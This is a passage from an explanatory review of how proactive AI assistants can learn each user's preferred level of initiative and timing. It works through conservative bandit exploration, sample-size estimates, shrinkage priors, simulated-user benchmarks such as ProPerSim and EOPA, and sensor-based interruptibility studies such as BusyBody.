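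Asking first works as the default here because it builds a budget, which silence can't do because it earns nothing. With the values used earlier, a question gains 0.8 if Omar wants help and loses 0.2 if he doesn't, so at 60% it earns 0.4 on average. If α is 10%, each question adds 0.04 to the budget. Sending an invitation without asking could lose 1 and would also fall 0.36 short of the required earnings, so the assistant has to save up 1.36 first, which takes 34 questions. Ruth, for whom an unwanted action loses 3, would get 84 questions first. At five a day, this is about a week for Omar and 17 days for Ruth. The calculation assumes the worst outcome each time, and the assistant could save up less for later trials as it gathered evidence that they usually go well.

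How the assistant uses its budget affects what the user sees. Wu and colleagues show that asking questions until the assistant has saved enough for the whole learning period, then experimenting freely, multiplies the regret. Their better method mixes occasional trials in with the default and adds only a fixed amount to the regret. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to decisions that depend on context.

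A limit on total losses can still allow a single bad action. Hundreds of useful questions could offset the loss from paying the wrong supplier, so the assistant could make that payment and stay within the limit. Payments therefore need a stronger requirement that every action be safe, which *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) distinguishes from cumulative limits.

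Exploring by acting is also different because it can change the situation the assistant faces next. If Ruth dismisses a suggestion, she loses a few seconds and can still answer the email. If the assistant sends a client the wrong price, going back to asking first won't repair the damage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general point that exploration can lead to states where even the safe default performs badly. It therefore makes sense to explore with suggestions and questions, and to take irreversible actions only after the user has approved them.

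### How many suggestions it takes

Suppose Ruth accepts about 60% of suggestions of a certain kind, and the assistant wants to estimate this rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of suggestions is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²,

where p is the true rate and m is the margin of error. With p = 0.6 and m = 0.1, n is about 92. At five suggestions a day, this takes about 18 days. If the assistant learns separately for eight contexts, such as meetings, invoices and travel, it needs about 740 suggestions, which takes about five months. Halving the margin to five points would make all of this four times as long.

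Only suggestions that get a clear reaction count toward the 92, and many get no reaction. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), 12 people used a proactive agent for daily planning, and 109 of the 336 conversations (32%) ended with the agent's last message unanswered. If a third of Ruth's suggestions got no reaction, the 18 days would become 27. Rare tasks take longer still. If she gets three meeting emails a week, 92 suggestions take seven months.

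The assistant also has to compare the acceptance rates for drafts and questions, because one rate alone doesn't measure how much initiative the user wants. If both rates are near 60%, it needs about 184 drafts and 184 questions to estimate the difference to within ten percentage points, which takes 74 days for one context.

Changing preferences limit how much the assistant can learn from more data. If it uses only reactions from the last 30 days, it has 150, or about 19 for each of the eight contexts. The margin of error for each context is then 22 points, and waiting longer won't reduce it.

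### What makes it faster

The assistant only needs to know whether Omar's acceptance rate is above his threshold of 0.5. It could keep a running count and decide when acceptances lead dismissals by eight, or the reverse. If his true rate is 60%, this takes 37 suggestions on average, or about a week, and gives the wrong answer about 4% of the time. If his rate is 90%, it takes about ten suggestions.

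The rule is much less reliable when Omar's rate, p, is close to the threshold, but mistakes matter less there. Each suggestion gains him (B + C) × (p − threshold) on average, where B is the gain from wanted help and C is the loss from unwanted help. At a rate of 55%, he gains only 0.1 per suggestion, so he loses little if the assistant wrongly stays silent.

Asking directly is faster still. Suppose Omar's answer to "Would you like me to draft invitations?" correctly predicts which side of the threshold he is on nine times out of ten. If the assistant is deciding whether his acceptance rate is 60% or 40%, this answer is as informative as between five and six more acceptances than refusals, a lead that would take about 27 suggestions to build up. Eight questions on the first day could replace several weeks of trial and error. However, the nine-in-ten accuracy is an assumption, and people may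 not know what they will want.

The assistant can also share data across contexts. If Ruth felt the same about all eight, it could pool the data and finish in 18 days. More realistically, her rates vary around an average. If they typically differ from it by ten points (one standard deviation) and the assistant already knows the average, that knowledge replaces about 24 suggestions in each context, and the remaining 68 would take a little under four months instead of five. If they typically differ by only five points, the average alone is accurate enough for most contexts. But Ruth may welcome help with seven kinds of task and hate it with the eighth, and pooling would make the assistant slower to detect this.

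### Users who switch it off

All these calculations assume that the user keeps using the feature. An early run of bad suggestions might make Ruth turn it off, which would end the learning and any benefit from it.

Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, model a platform that gains more from doing more, such as sending more newsletters, until it crosses a user's hidden limit and loses that user for good. They prove that, if the limit is fixed and the platform knows how limits vary across users, it should choose one level and keep it rather than start low and increase gradually. Suppose it plans to send three newsletters a week and then five to everyone who stays. People who can't stand three will leave whether it starts with three or five. For everyone else, the platform has already decided that five is worth the risk, so it might as well start with five.

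Maximizing a platform's total gain can drive many users away. In one of the paper's examples, users' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the platform's gain equals the level it chooses. Its total gain is highest at a level of 0.5, which makes half the users leave immediately. An assistant designed to help each user would need a different goal.

Gradual learning becomes worthwhile if some users stay after a bad experience and the platform can tell that it crossed their limit. The platform's best strategy is then to narrow down the limit for a while and stop before finding it exactly, because further tests aren't worth the risk. In Johari and Schmit's example, the platform never gets close to 0.9 for a user with that limit. When users are likely to leave after one mistake and the platform gives the future enough weight, it should also start more cautiously. So an assistant that gives Ruth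 less help than she would like may have made a reasonable decision.

In other models, users may stay after a mistake. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) assumes that each user tolerates a set number of mistakes before leaving. *Thompson Sampling for a Fatigue-aware Online Recommendation System* (2019) assumes that each unsatisfying item has the same chance of driving the user away. Under the second assumption, the risk of losing a user while making the estimates above depends heavily on the size of that chance. At a 60% acceptance rate, 92 suggestions include about 37 unwanted ones, and the quicker test of which side of the threshold Omar is on includes about 15.

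| Chance of switching off after each unwanted suggestion | Users lost after 15 | Users lost after 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 31% |
| 5% | 54% | 85% |
| 10% | 79% | 98% |

Nobody seems to have measured which row is realistic. Johari and Schmit's work is theoretical, and they left tests on real systems to future research. No published study appears to count how many bad interventions people tolerate before they disable an assistant.

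The closest evidence on the cost of exploring is about whether proactive help annoys people. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), which tested an agent that helps people while they play a game, four of ten players complained about proactive interruptions. They rarely objected to the content of the help, and several liked the explanations they had asked for. *Need Help?* (2024) tested proactive programming assistants that increased the number of tasks people completed by 12–18% on average. Between 80% and 90% of participants preferred the proactive assistant to an ordinary chat assistant, but only half preferred a version that made suggestions more often. An assistant that makes more suggestions to learn faster may therefore annoy some users.

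## Starting from other people's data

An assistant needs fewer test suggestions for a new user if it already knows how other people have reacted. Researchers call the period in which it has little or no data on someone the cold start, and the usual remedy is a hierarchical model. The model assumes that each user accepts a given kind of suggestion at their own rate, and that these rates vary around a population average. The assistant starts from the average and moves toward the user's own rate as reactions come in:

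estimate = (accepted + k × population rate) / (shown + k).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each person's result toward the average. The formula treats a new user as someone who has already seen k suggestions and accepted them at the population rate. The imaginary acceptances and dismissals used earlier for Omar work the same way, except that they weren't based on anyone's data. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a review, recommends treating all rates as equally likely when nothing is known and using existing data otherwise.

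Suppose Lena joins the office where Ruth and Omar work. Her colleagues accept 60% of draft invitations on average, but Lena wants only 20% of them.

| Drafts shown | Accepted | Estimate with k = 5 | With k = 20 | With k = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| 50 | 10 | 24% | 31% | 46% |

After k drafts, Lena's own reactions make up half of the estimate. If her action threshold is 0.5 and she keeps accepting 20% of drafts, the estimate drops below the threshold after about two drafts when k = 5, seven when k = 20 and 32 when k = 95.

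The right k depends on how much people differ. If m is the population rate and v is the variance of users' true rates, then

k = m × (1 − m) / v − 1.

If the average rate is 60%, k should be 5 when users' rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 20 when it is about 11 points, and 95 when it is 5 points. Observed rates vary more than users' true rates because of chance. If each colleague has seen 20 drafts and the observed rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, about half of that variance is due to chance, so k should be about 20 rather than the 10 you would get by ignoring chance.

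The population rate can also be misleading. If people who disliked the drafts have switched them off, recent data come mostly from people who like them. Lena's dismissals will correct a rate that is too high for her, but if the rate is below Ruth's threshold, an assistant that doesn't explore will stay silent and get no feedback to correct it.

Some recent assistants also use this kind of smoothing, including the one in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026).

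### Pooling data in a health app

Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) developed IntelligentPooling, a method that learns how much to rely on other users' data when estimating each user's response. They designed it for HeartSteps, a phone app that decides up to five times a day whether to suggest a short walk. The method models each user's response as a population value plus a personal deviation, and it regularly re-estimates how large the deviations tend to be. Everyone gets nearly the same estimate if the deviations are close to zero, but each person's estimate depends almost entirely on their own data if the deviations are very large. The method then uses Thompson sampling to choose an action.

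Tomkins and colleagues tested this method on simulated users based on an earlier trial with 41 sedentary adults. Overall, the method had 26% lower regret than a leading alternative. In one test, the users formed two hidden groups, and the app chose between a walking suggestion and a shorter message about sitting less. The walking suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other.

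| Method | Walking suggestions to the first group | To the second group |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 49% | 46% |
| A separate policy for each person | 65% | 49% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |
| Best possible choices | 75% | 25% |

The shared policy treated the groups almost alike and suited neither. Learning separately for each person was too slow. IntelligentPooling came closer to suiting both groups overall, although an older method with partly correct information about which users were similar did about as well here (57% and 35%). Some of the remaining gap comes from exploration, because the researchers kept the probability of a walking suggestion between 10% and 80%.

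Other people's data can also show how preferences change over time. In another simulation, users gradually tired of the messages until sending them did harm. In the tenth week, an extended version of the method still sent messages 30% of the time to the first users who joined, but only 6% of the time to the last. By then it had data from earlier users who had lost interest.

The evidence from real people is limited. In a 90-day trial, ten people with high blood pressure used the method, which also drew on data from ten earlier participants. The app could use only about 23% of the 450 planned decision points per person, or roughly 100 each. The researchers found little sign that suggestions helped one participant in the situation they examined, and they think a shared policy might have sent that person too many. The pilot had no comparison group, and Tomkins and colleagues present it only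 as a test of feasibility.

HeartSteps counts steps whether or not it has sent a message, so it can also learn from the times it sends nothing. Most assistants lack this advantage.

### When nobody is average

Suppose half of all users want 90% of the drafts an assistant could show them, and the other half want 30%. The average is 60%, which matches neither group. If a draft is worth showing only when the user is more than 50% likely to want it, an assistant that starts from this average will show drafts to everyone, and the users who want only 30% will be worse off than if it had shown them none.

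How long this lasts depends on whether the designer knows how much people differ. The formula for k gives about 1.7 here, so after two dismissals the estimate falls to 27%. If the designer assumed that people were more alike and set k to 20, the estimate would still be 55%. The assistant can instead model the two groups. The chance that a user belongs to the keener group then falls from 50% to 12.5% after one dismissal and to 2% after two. Clear groups can therefore make learning faster if the assistant knows about them.

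Real users rarely fall into such neat groups, and someone may belong to one group for meetings and another for invoices. A small group can also go unnoticed. If 5% of users want no drafts at all and the rest are similar to one another, the k estimated from the data will be high, and those 5% will have to dismiss many drafts before the assistant stops.

### Training on simulated people

A company launching a new assistant has no earlier users to learn from. Xuan and colleagues used simulated users instead. They took 1,000 adult profiles from a dataset based on US census statistics and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each profile. Whenever an assistant might have stepped in, the simulated user judged a proposed intervention, gave reasons and described a better response. This produced about 100,000 training examples, each labeled with the relevant kinds of preference, such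 as timing, control or phrasing. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a language model small enough to run on a phone, to write suitable responses and identify which preferences mattered.

The system adapts the model to one person using activation steering. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which influence what it writes next. The system averages the activations for responses the user rejected or ignored, then computes a second average for the user's comments on what the assistant should have done. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a direction. Adding a small amount of that direction to the activations while the model is writing shifts the response toward what the user asked for. The model doesn't change, so the phone only has to store a few directions and strengths for each user, with separate ones for each of the five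 kinds of preference.

A strength increases, up to a limit, after a rejection, an ignored suggestion or a rating below three out of five. Xuan and colleagues call counting ignored suggestions as rejections a practical approximation. Without recent feedback, the strength fades and the assistant returns toward its population behaviour, whereas under shrinkage old reactions keep their weight. This fading could bring back a problem the user has already corrected, because people stop complaining once something is fixed.

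The study compared six versions of the assistant on simulated users. "Timing" is the share of moments when the assistant and the simulated user agreed on whether the assistant should intervene. "Quality" is the simulated user's average rating of the interventions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14% | 0.80 |
| Trained on responses only | 39% | 0.86 |
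| Trained on responses and kinds of preference | 82% | 0.92 |
| The same, with five relevant past interactions in the prompt | 84% | 0.72 |
| The same, retrained on the user's preferences | 90% | 0.94 |
| The same, with steering | 88% | 0.94 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the population training. In a separate analysis of the full set of interactions, steering improved timing by 10 points for kinds of activity absent from the training data, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 20 points. Quality didn't improve. The untrained model is also a weak baseline, since a coin toss would score about 50% on timing.

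The personas are a bigger problem. The steered assistant's timing score was 88% when GPT-4.1 played the users, but 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama-3.1-70B. The assistant seems to have learned when GPT-4.1's simulated users want help, and other models simulate users who want it at different times. Going from ten to 100 personas improved timing and quality, but going from 100 to 1,000 made both slightly worse. Xuan and colleagues suspect that the additional personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. Five people who checked 600 examples found most of them plausible but gave variety the lowest score, 3.21 out of 5. If simulated users vary less than real ones, a prior based on them will have too high a k, and the assistant will be slow to adapt to anyone unusual.

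The researchers also ran a two-part study with 34 people. In the first part, each participant compared ten pairs of responses to everyday situations shown in a storyboard. Participants preferred the personalised response 62% of the time. But the assistant had personalised these responses for synthetic personas, not for the participants, so the result is weak evidence of how well it adapts to an individual.

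The second part dealt more directly with how an assistant learns what each user wants. Participants went through ten storyboard situations with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that didn't, or one that alternated between the two. On average, those with the adaptive assistant gave higher ratings for trust, comfort, satisfaction and perceived adaptation, and ratings for the alternating version generally fell in between. With only about 11 people per group, Xuan and colleagues treat these results as descriptive. Participants also rated five aspects of every intervention and could explain what they wanted changed, which is far more feedback than an assistant would normally get in ten interactions.

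### Profiles and setup questions

An assistant could also use facts about a new user to choose a better starting point than the overall average. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such facts help predict what people want to do on their phones. For a month, 95 people in mainland China recorded what they were about to do and then did it, producing 21,437 examples. Each person's profile, taken from a questionnaire, included age, sex, occupation, address, marital status and phone brand.

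GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the person's intention 7.2% of the time when given the profile, the time, the type of location and up to 20 recent intentions. Its accuracy fell to 6.5% without the profile, 6.1% without the location and 4.1% without the time. The main test had 1,000 cases, so the profile added about seven correct predictions, which could easily be chance.

Personal history helped much more. When the model also saw the first three screenshots of what the person was doing, it succeeded 4.3% of the time without any history, 9.9% with 20 recent intentions and 13.8% with a summary of the 20 most relevant ones from the person's whole history. Data from other people helped too. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on the recordings, raising its success rate on the main test from 3.1% to 19.9%. It succeeded in 15.1% of cases from three people whose data they had left out of the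 training.

These experiments measured how well a model can predict what someone wants to do, not whether they want an assistant to do it for them. Age and occupation might predict how much initiative someone wants better or worse than they predict phone use. But the results give little reason to expect a demographic questionnaire to help much.

Questions about initiative itself should be more useful, such as "Should I draft invitations, or ask you first?" The assistant can use the answer to choose a prior. If previous users who answered "ask first" went on to accept 30% of drafts, Lena's estimate would start at 30% instead of 60%, before she had dismissed any drafts. This is especially valuable for people who are unlike the majority. HeartSteps used a simple version of the idea by letting participants choose the five times of day when it could send suggestions.

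The main objection is that many people don't yet have a stable idea of how much initiative a proactive assistant should take, as Xuan and colleagues point out. An answer given on the first day should therefore count as much as the user's reactions to a few suggestions, not as a permanent rule. A long questionnaire also annoys people before the assistant has done anything for them.

### A cautious default

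The assistant could instead start everyone at a low initiative level, such as asking before it drafts. This needs no data about other people and protects users who would hate the average setting. In the example with two equal groups, suppose everyone shares Omar's values from earlier. A draft is worth +1 if the user wants it and −1 if not, and a question is worth +0.8 if the user wants a draft and −0.2 if not.

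| Starting level | Keen users (want help 90% of the time) | Reluctant users (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Ask first | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Keen users lose little when the assistant asks first, and reluctant users do better than if it stayed silent. Asking also gives the assistant reactions to learn from. But this advantage depends on unwanted questions carrying only a small penalty. If the penalty were 0.6 instead of 0.2, reluctant users would lose 0.18 each time. If nearly everyone were keen, starting with drafts would be better on average.

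A cautious default can also become permanent if the assistant never tries taking more initiative, and people who would welcome more help may not realise it is available. Caution makes most sense when mistakes do a lot of harm. If paying the wrong invoice does 50 times as much harm as paying the right one does good, the assistant should be about 98% sure that a payment is right before making it without asking. Even if other users approve 95% of such payments, an assistant that starts from their data should still ask Lena first.

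## Predicting from sensors when a person can be interrupted

Even an assistant that always asks first will annoy Lena if it asks during a phone call. It could learn about timing from her reactions, but those also depend on what it says and how much initiative it takes. Researchers have therefore tried a more direct method. They ask people how interruptible they are, record sensor data at the same time, and train a model to predict the answers from that data.

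The answers usually come from experience sampling, in which a device prompts people at random moments during their normal day. Random prompts avoid one-sided feedback because they also cover moments when a cautious assistant would have stayed silent. But each prompt is an interruption, and people are least likely to answer when they are busiest, so researchers have to decide what a missing answer means. The question is also vague, because someone who says she is interruptible may be thinking of a quick question from a colleague or of an email alert.

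### The Carnegie Mellon office studies

For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues recorded four university administrators in their offices for 14 to 22 workdays each. About twice an hour, a computer asked them to rate their interruptibility from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible), which produced 672 ratings. The ratings differed a good deal between people, with one administrator reporting being highly interruptible at 32% of the prompts and another at only 7%.

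Before building any sensors, the researchers had human coders watch the recordings and note things a sensor might detect, such as whether anyone was talking. The best model based on these notes told the 5s from all other ratings with 82.4% accuracy. Always predicting "not a 5" would have scored 68.0%. Forty people who watched short clips from just before the prompts scored 76.9%, and they tended to rate the administrators as more interruptible than the administrators rated themselves. Predicting only from whether anyone in the office was talking gave 75.9% accuracy.

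That last figure partly reflects how the researchers treated missing answers. In 54 cases, an administrator heard the prompt but didn't answer within 30 seconds, usually because of a phone call or a visitor. The researchers counted these as 5s, and they make up a quarter of all the 5s. This was a sensible guess, but it made talking a better predictor of the label. The researchers also tested the model on other ratings from the same four people, so the results don't show how well it would work for other people.

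Fogarty, Hudson and Lai, in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, then used real sensors with ten employees of a corporate research laboratory. They installed microphones, motion detectors, and switches on doors and phones, and logged activity on each person's computer. They collected 975 ratings of interruptibility, with most participants giving about 100 each. One intern found the prompts for ratings so annoying that she asked to have the sensors removed early.

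| Model trained and tested on | Accuracy | Always predicting "not a 5" |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people | 79.5% | 70.1% |
| Two managers | 87.7% | 70.3% |
| Five researchers | 81.1% | 68.0% |
| Three interns | 80.1% | 73.6% |

Taken together, the three group models were right 82.3% of the time, about three points better than the general model. The same behaviour could mean different things in different jobs. Managers were more interruptible when moving the mouse, whereas researchers were less interruptible when moving it in their programming software. The study trained these models for types of job, not for each person.

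Accuracy also overstates how useful the general model was. The model identified only 135 of the 292 moments that people rated 5, or 46%. An assistant that relied only on this model to decide when to hold back would still interrupt at more than half of the worst moments.

The general model's accuracy rose quickly with the first tenth of the training data, about 88 ratings, and slowly after that. With a prompt every 40 minutes, one person would need about seven full workdays to provide that many. Adding the managers' 212 ratings to the model for the research staff, at a fifth of the normal weight, improved its early accuracy, but the advantage disappeared as the model got more data from the research staff. At that weight, the managers' ratings counted as about 42 extra ratings, much like the k imaginary reactions in the shrinkage formula.

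### BusyBody and choosing when to ask

*BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible at Microsoft Research, describes a program that trained a separate model for each user. The program asked users in a pop-up whether they were busy, and combined their answers with data on computer use, calendar entries, location and nearby conversation. Users could also put a dollar price on being interrupted. If Ruth set it at $1 when busy and nothing when free, a 30% chance that she was busy would make the expected cost 30 cents. This is one way to get a figure for C, although nobody had to pay it. Other programs could use the expected cost to decide whether to show an alert. Horvitz (2005) applied similar models to phone calls in a prototype called Bayesphone.

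After several weeks, the models for four participants were 87% accurate (based on 2,365 cases), 85% (1,449), 71% (470) and 70% (789). The paper gives no baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the models had learned. It also doesn't compare them with a general model, though the researchers had built a way to start from a shared model and rely more on the personal one as data came in.

The participants found the prompts somewhat annoying. An earlier project by Horvitz and Apacible had avoided prompts by asking three office workers to label recordings of themselves afterwards, but it covered only 15 hours of work. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) looked for better times to ask. For two weeks, 37 Microsoft employees each used one of four versions of BusyBody. One prompted them at random, and another did so when its model's prediction of whether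 they were busy was uncertain. A third prompted them when the expected value of the answer outweighed the disruption of asking. The fourth did the same, but could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the situation and bring them back later.

| When BusyBody asked | Prompts per day | Accuracy after one week | After two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 63% | 66% | 7.4 |
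| When unsure | 19.7 | 61% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When the answer was worth the cost | 16.2 | 71% | 71% | 6.2 |
| The same, setting aside old answers | 4.7 | 67% | 70% | 4.9 |

The fourth version needed about 36 prompts per person, nearly all in the first week, while random prompting used 256 over the two weeks. All four versions also sent two random prompts an hour to test the models, so even the version with the fewest prompts interrupted people more often than the table shows.

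The accuracy figures are less impressive. People in the random group answered "busy" to 73% of their prompts. If they answered "busy" equally often in the test prompts, a program that always predicted "busy" would have been more accurate than their models, which were right 66% of the time. Each model also learned only from its own user, so the study can't show whether a general model would have done better.

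In a survey afterwards, 22 of 36 respondents said training such a system would be worth the effort, but 24 wanted the prompts to stop after a few days. An assistant that keeps asking for months would probably need to ask rarely.

### Breakpoints between tasks

A microphone can detect that Ruth is talking but not that she is absorbed in a spreadsheet. Fogarty, Ko and colleagues note in *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* that earlier work had mainly reported results on social engagement, such as conversation. Other researchers looked for good moments to interrupt within a task. The 2017 survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* traces this idea to Miyata and Norman, who suggested in 1986 that people mind interruptions less in some phases of a task than in others.

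A breakpoint is the moment between two meaningful units of work, such as finishing one document and opening the next. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, interrupted people at the subtask boundaries with the lowest predicted mental workload, at those with the highest, and at random moments. People interrupted at the predicted low-workload boundaries were less annoyed and returned to their work sooner. The time it takes to return, called the resumption lag, is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on people judging how interruptible they are.

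The 2005 study used models of specific tasks, but most office work doesn't follow a fixed sequence of steps. In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Bailey had six people record at least an hour of their own writing, image editing or programming. Twenty-four observers watched the recordings and marked 3,074 breakpoints of three sizes. Moving to another paragraph might be a fine breakpoint, switching documents a medium one, and leaving the work to check email a coarse one. The researchers used the breakpoints that many observers agreed on to train models that detect breakpoints from on-screen activity. They report reasonably high accuracy across tasks.

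The method is general, so a new user wouldn't have to label anything. The wait is also short. If Ruth has just passed a fine breakpoint, the next one comes after about two minutes on average, and the next coarse one after about seven. Most suggestions about a Thursday meeting can wait that long. However, the breakpoints were chosen by observers rather than by the people doing the work, and six people are too few to show how much workers differ.

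### Learning which phone notifications to block

Waiting for a better moment doesn't help if the user never wants the notification. *PrefMiner* (Mehrotra, Hendley and Musolesi, 2016) presents an Android app that learns which notifications each user dismisses and turns the pattern into readable rules, such as "dismiss WhatsApp messages from Alice at work". It groups each app's notifications by the words in their titles, then looks for groups that the user usually dismisses in particular circumstances. It suggests a rule only if the rule covers enough notifications and holds often enough, and the user decides whether to switch it on.

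Rules based on a notification's title and the user's location predicted dismissals with more than 91% precision on stored data from people who had taken part in an earlier study for at least 14 days. Adding the user's activity or the time of day didn't help. Each user had their own rules, so the result doesn't show how personal rules compare with a general model.

Sixteen people then used the app for 15 days. It suggested 179 rules, and they accepted 57% of them. Mehrotra and colleagues report that the app filtered notifications with a recall of 46% and a precision of 100%, but they counted every blocked notification as correct because the user had approved the rule behind it. The acceptance rate is more informative, because the app derived the rules from people's own dismissals and they still didn't accept 43% of them. Someone may dismiss a message because they have already read it, and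 still want the next one. The researchers partly addressed this problem by excluding apps whose notifications a user never clicked, such as alarms and battery warnings.

*Alert Now or Never* also found that timing is only part of the problem. During a week of experience sampling, 35 smartphone users preferred silencing unwanted alerts to delaying them. When explaining their preferences, they cited the notification's content more often than what they were doing at the time.

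### Interruptible people may not want help

These studies show that bad moments to interrupt someone are partly predictable and that the best cues vary with the person or the job. They don't show how much initiative anyone wants. Ruth may be free and still prefer to write her own invitation. She may also be grateful when an assistant interrupts her busiest hour with a missing budget figure. Fogarty and colleagues cite an experience-sampling study in which managers wanted uninterrupted time but also valued the information that some interruptions brought.

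In the formula for acceptance, an interruptibility model helps to estimate m, the chance that the moment is right, but not i, the chance that the user welcomes this much initiative. Knowing m can still help the assistant learn i, because a dismissal at a bad moment is much weaker evidence that the user doesn't welcome the initiative. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth welcomes drafts, and the content is right 90% of the time. Assume she accepts a draft only if she welcomes drafts and both the content and the moment are right. If she dismisses one at a moment that was 90% likely to suit her, the assistant's estimate of i falls to 0.19 / (0.19 + 1), or 16%. If the moment had only a 30% chance of suiting her, the estimate falls to 0.73 / (0.73 + 1), or 42%.

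The programs in these studies also mostly just decided whether to let through alerts, messages and calls that would have arrived anyway. An assistant that can write or send an invitation can help or do harm in more ways, and a rating of general interruptibility does not measure how helpful or harmful its actions would be.

### Tests with language models

An's survey found that recent work on proactive agents hardly cites this research. He sees evaluation as the main obstacle and proposes a benchmark that explicitly counts the disruption that interruptions cause. As a first check, he ran its scoring system on 131.5 hours of seeded labels and found that it gave his reference policies different scores. This check does not show that the scores match what users would prefer.

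*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* is the closest recent test of pairing a small timing model with language models. Its small model represents a person's computer activity as a network of events and the files, apps and web pages involved. After each event, it estimates whether help is warranted and picks out relevant items for a language model to use in a suggestion. The researchers paired the same small model with 14 language models, and F1 rose by an average of 16.7 points.

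Better timing accounts for only a small part of that gain. When the researchers kept the selected items and instructions but had the language model make a suggestion after every event, the average F1 was 3.2 points lower. One reason may be that most events in the training data called for help, so making a suggestion every time was usually right.

With one of the language models, Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 15% to 57%, which is above Omar's action threshold of 50% but well below Ruth's 75%. An automated judge scored the suggestions, so the study didn't measure how much the interruptions would disrupt anyone. The timing model also intervened whenever its estimate reached 0.5, regardless of the user, so Ruth and Omar would get the same interruptions if they did the same work.

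## Experiments with simulated users

Testing whether an assistant can learn how much help each user wants is slow with real people, who react to only a handful of suggestions a day. Researchers also don't know what those people would have wanted when the assistant stayed silent. Many researchers therefore have a language model play the user. They write a persona with habits and preferences, and the model reacts to the assistant as that person might. A simulated user can react thousands of times, and researchers can test several methods on the same persona. Because they know what the persona wants, they can count missed opportunities as well as unwanted interventions.

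### ProPerSim

In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 32 simulated people in a virtual home. Each persona combines high or low levels of five personality traits with an age, a job, interests and daily habits. GPT-4o plans each persona's day and acts it out in activities lasting 10 to 30 minutes. Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant sees what the persona is doing and either makes a suggestion or stays silent.

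Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then rates that choice on the persona's behalf. It gives one point each for content, frequency, timing and manner, for a maximum of 4. It rates silence the same way. Kim and colleagues chose the criteria using a survey of 353 people, and GPT-4o adapted them to each persona. For example, one persona, a retired teacher named Ryan, wants two or three suggestions a day, preferably around 9 a.m., after he has watered his plants, or around 6 p.m.

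The assistant they tested, ProPerAssistant, runs on Llama 3.3 70B. Its prompt includes a summary of the day so far and the five most similar past situations, with what it suggested each time. At each step it produces two candidate responses, one of which may be silence, and the persona rates both. After each simulated day, the researchers train the model on 200 randomly chosen pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to produce the better-rated response in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

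The average rating rose from 2.2 on the first day to about 3.3, and most of the improvement came early. The share of suggestions that scored at least 3 rose from 51% to 72%. The same language model, given past ratings in its prompt but no training, ended at about 2.5. Results varied between personas, from about 2.5 for one with complicated interests and a strict timetable to 3.8 for one with simpler tastes and regular habits.

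A couple of simulated weeks provide much more feedback than a real user would give in that time. A simulated day has about 360 steps, and the persona rates two responses at each, which makes about 700 ratings a day. Ruth, reacting to five suggestions a day, would need nearly five months to match one simulated day. The persona can also compare a suggestion with silence at the same moment, whereas Ruth experiences only one of them.

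The assistant also learned less about how often to speak than its ratings suggest. It began with about 24 suggestions an hour, speaking at every opportunity, and came down to about six. Although Kim and colleagues call this a more realistic level, it amounts to about 90 suggestions in a waking day, and Ryan wanted two or three. Even John, a sociable interior designer, wanted only about two every two to three hours. One possible reason is that silence averaged 0.61 out of 1 on content, compared with 0.83 for suggestions after training, which gave the assistant some incentive to keep talking.

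The researchers checked the simulation with people. Ten graduate students gave the personas' daily routines 8.25 out of 10 for naturalness, and three judged 91% of the ratings reasonable. These checks show that the ratings were plausible for someone like Ryan, but not that a real retired teacher would have reacted that way. The simulation isn't especially fast or cheap either, taking ten days on a high-end graphics processor and about $30 in fees per persona.

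### How EOPA learns when to speak

*Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* uses the same 32 personas to test a much lighter method called EOPA (Evidence-driven Online Preference Adaptation). It learns mostly by counting:

1. For each half-hour of the day and each stage of an activity, EOPA counts how many moments were welcome for an intervention and how many were not. The stage is how long the user has been doing the activity.
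2. When a new moment arrives, it estimates from the matching counts how likely an intervention is to be welcome. It uses the shrinkage formula with k = 2.5, but pulls the estimate toward this user's own overall rate instead of a population rate.
3. It divides the estimate by its standard deviation, which gives more weight to estimates based on more data.
4. It does the same for the type of activity, using counts from up to 12 groups of similar activities. The most similar groups count most.
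5. It adds the two scores, with an adjustable weight on the second, and intervenes if the total reaches a threshold. Only then does a language model write a message.
6. It updates the counts from the user's feedback. Periodically, it also replays recent decisions with other weights and thresholds and adopts changes that would have improved its F1 score.

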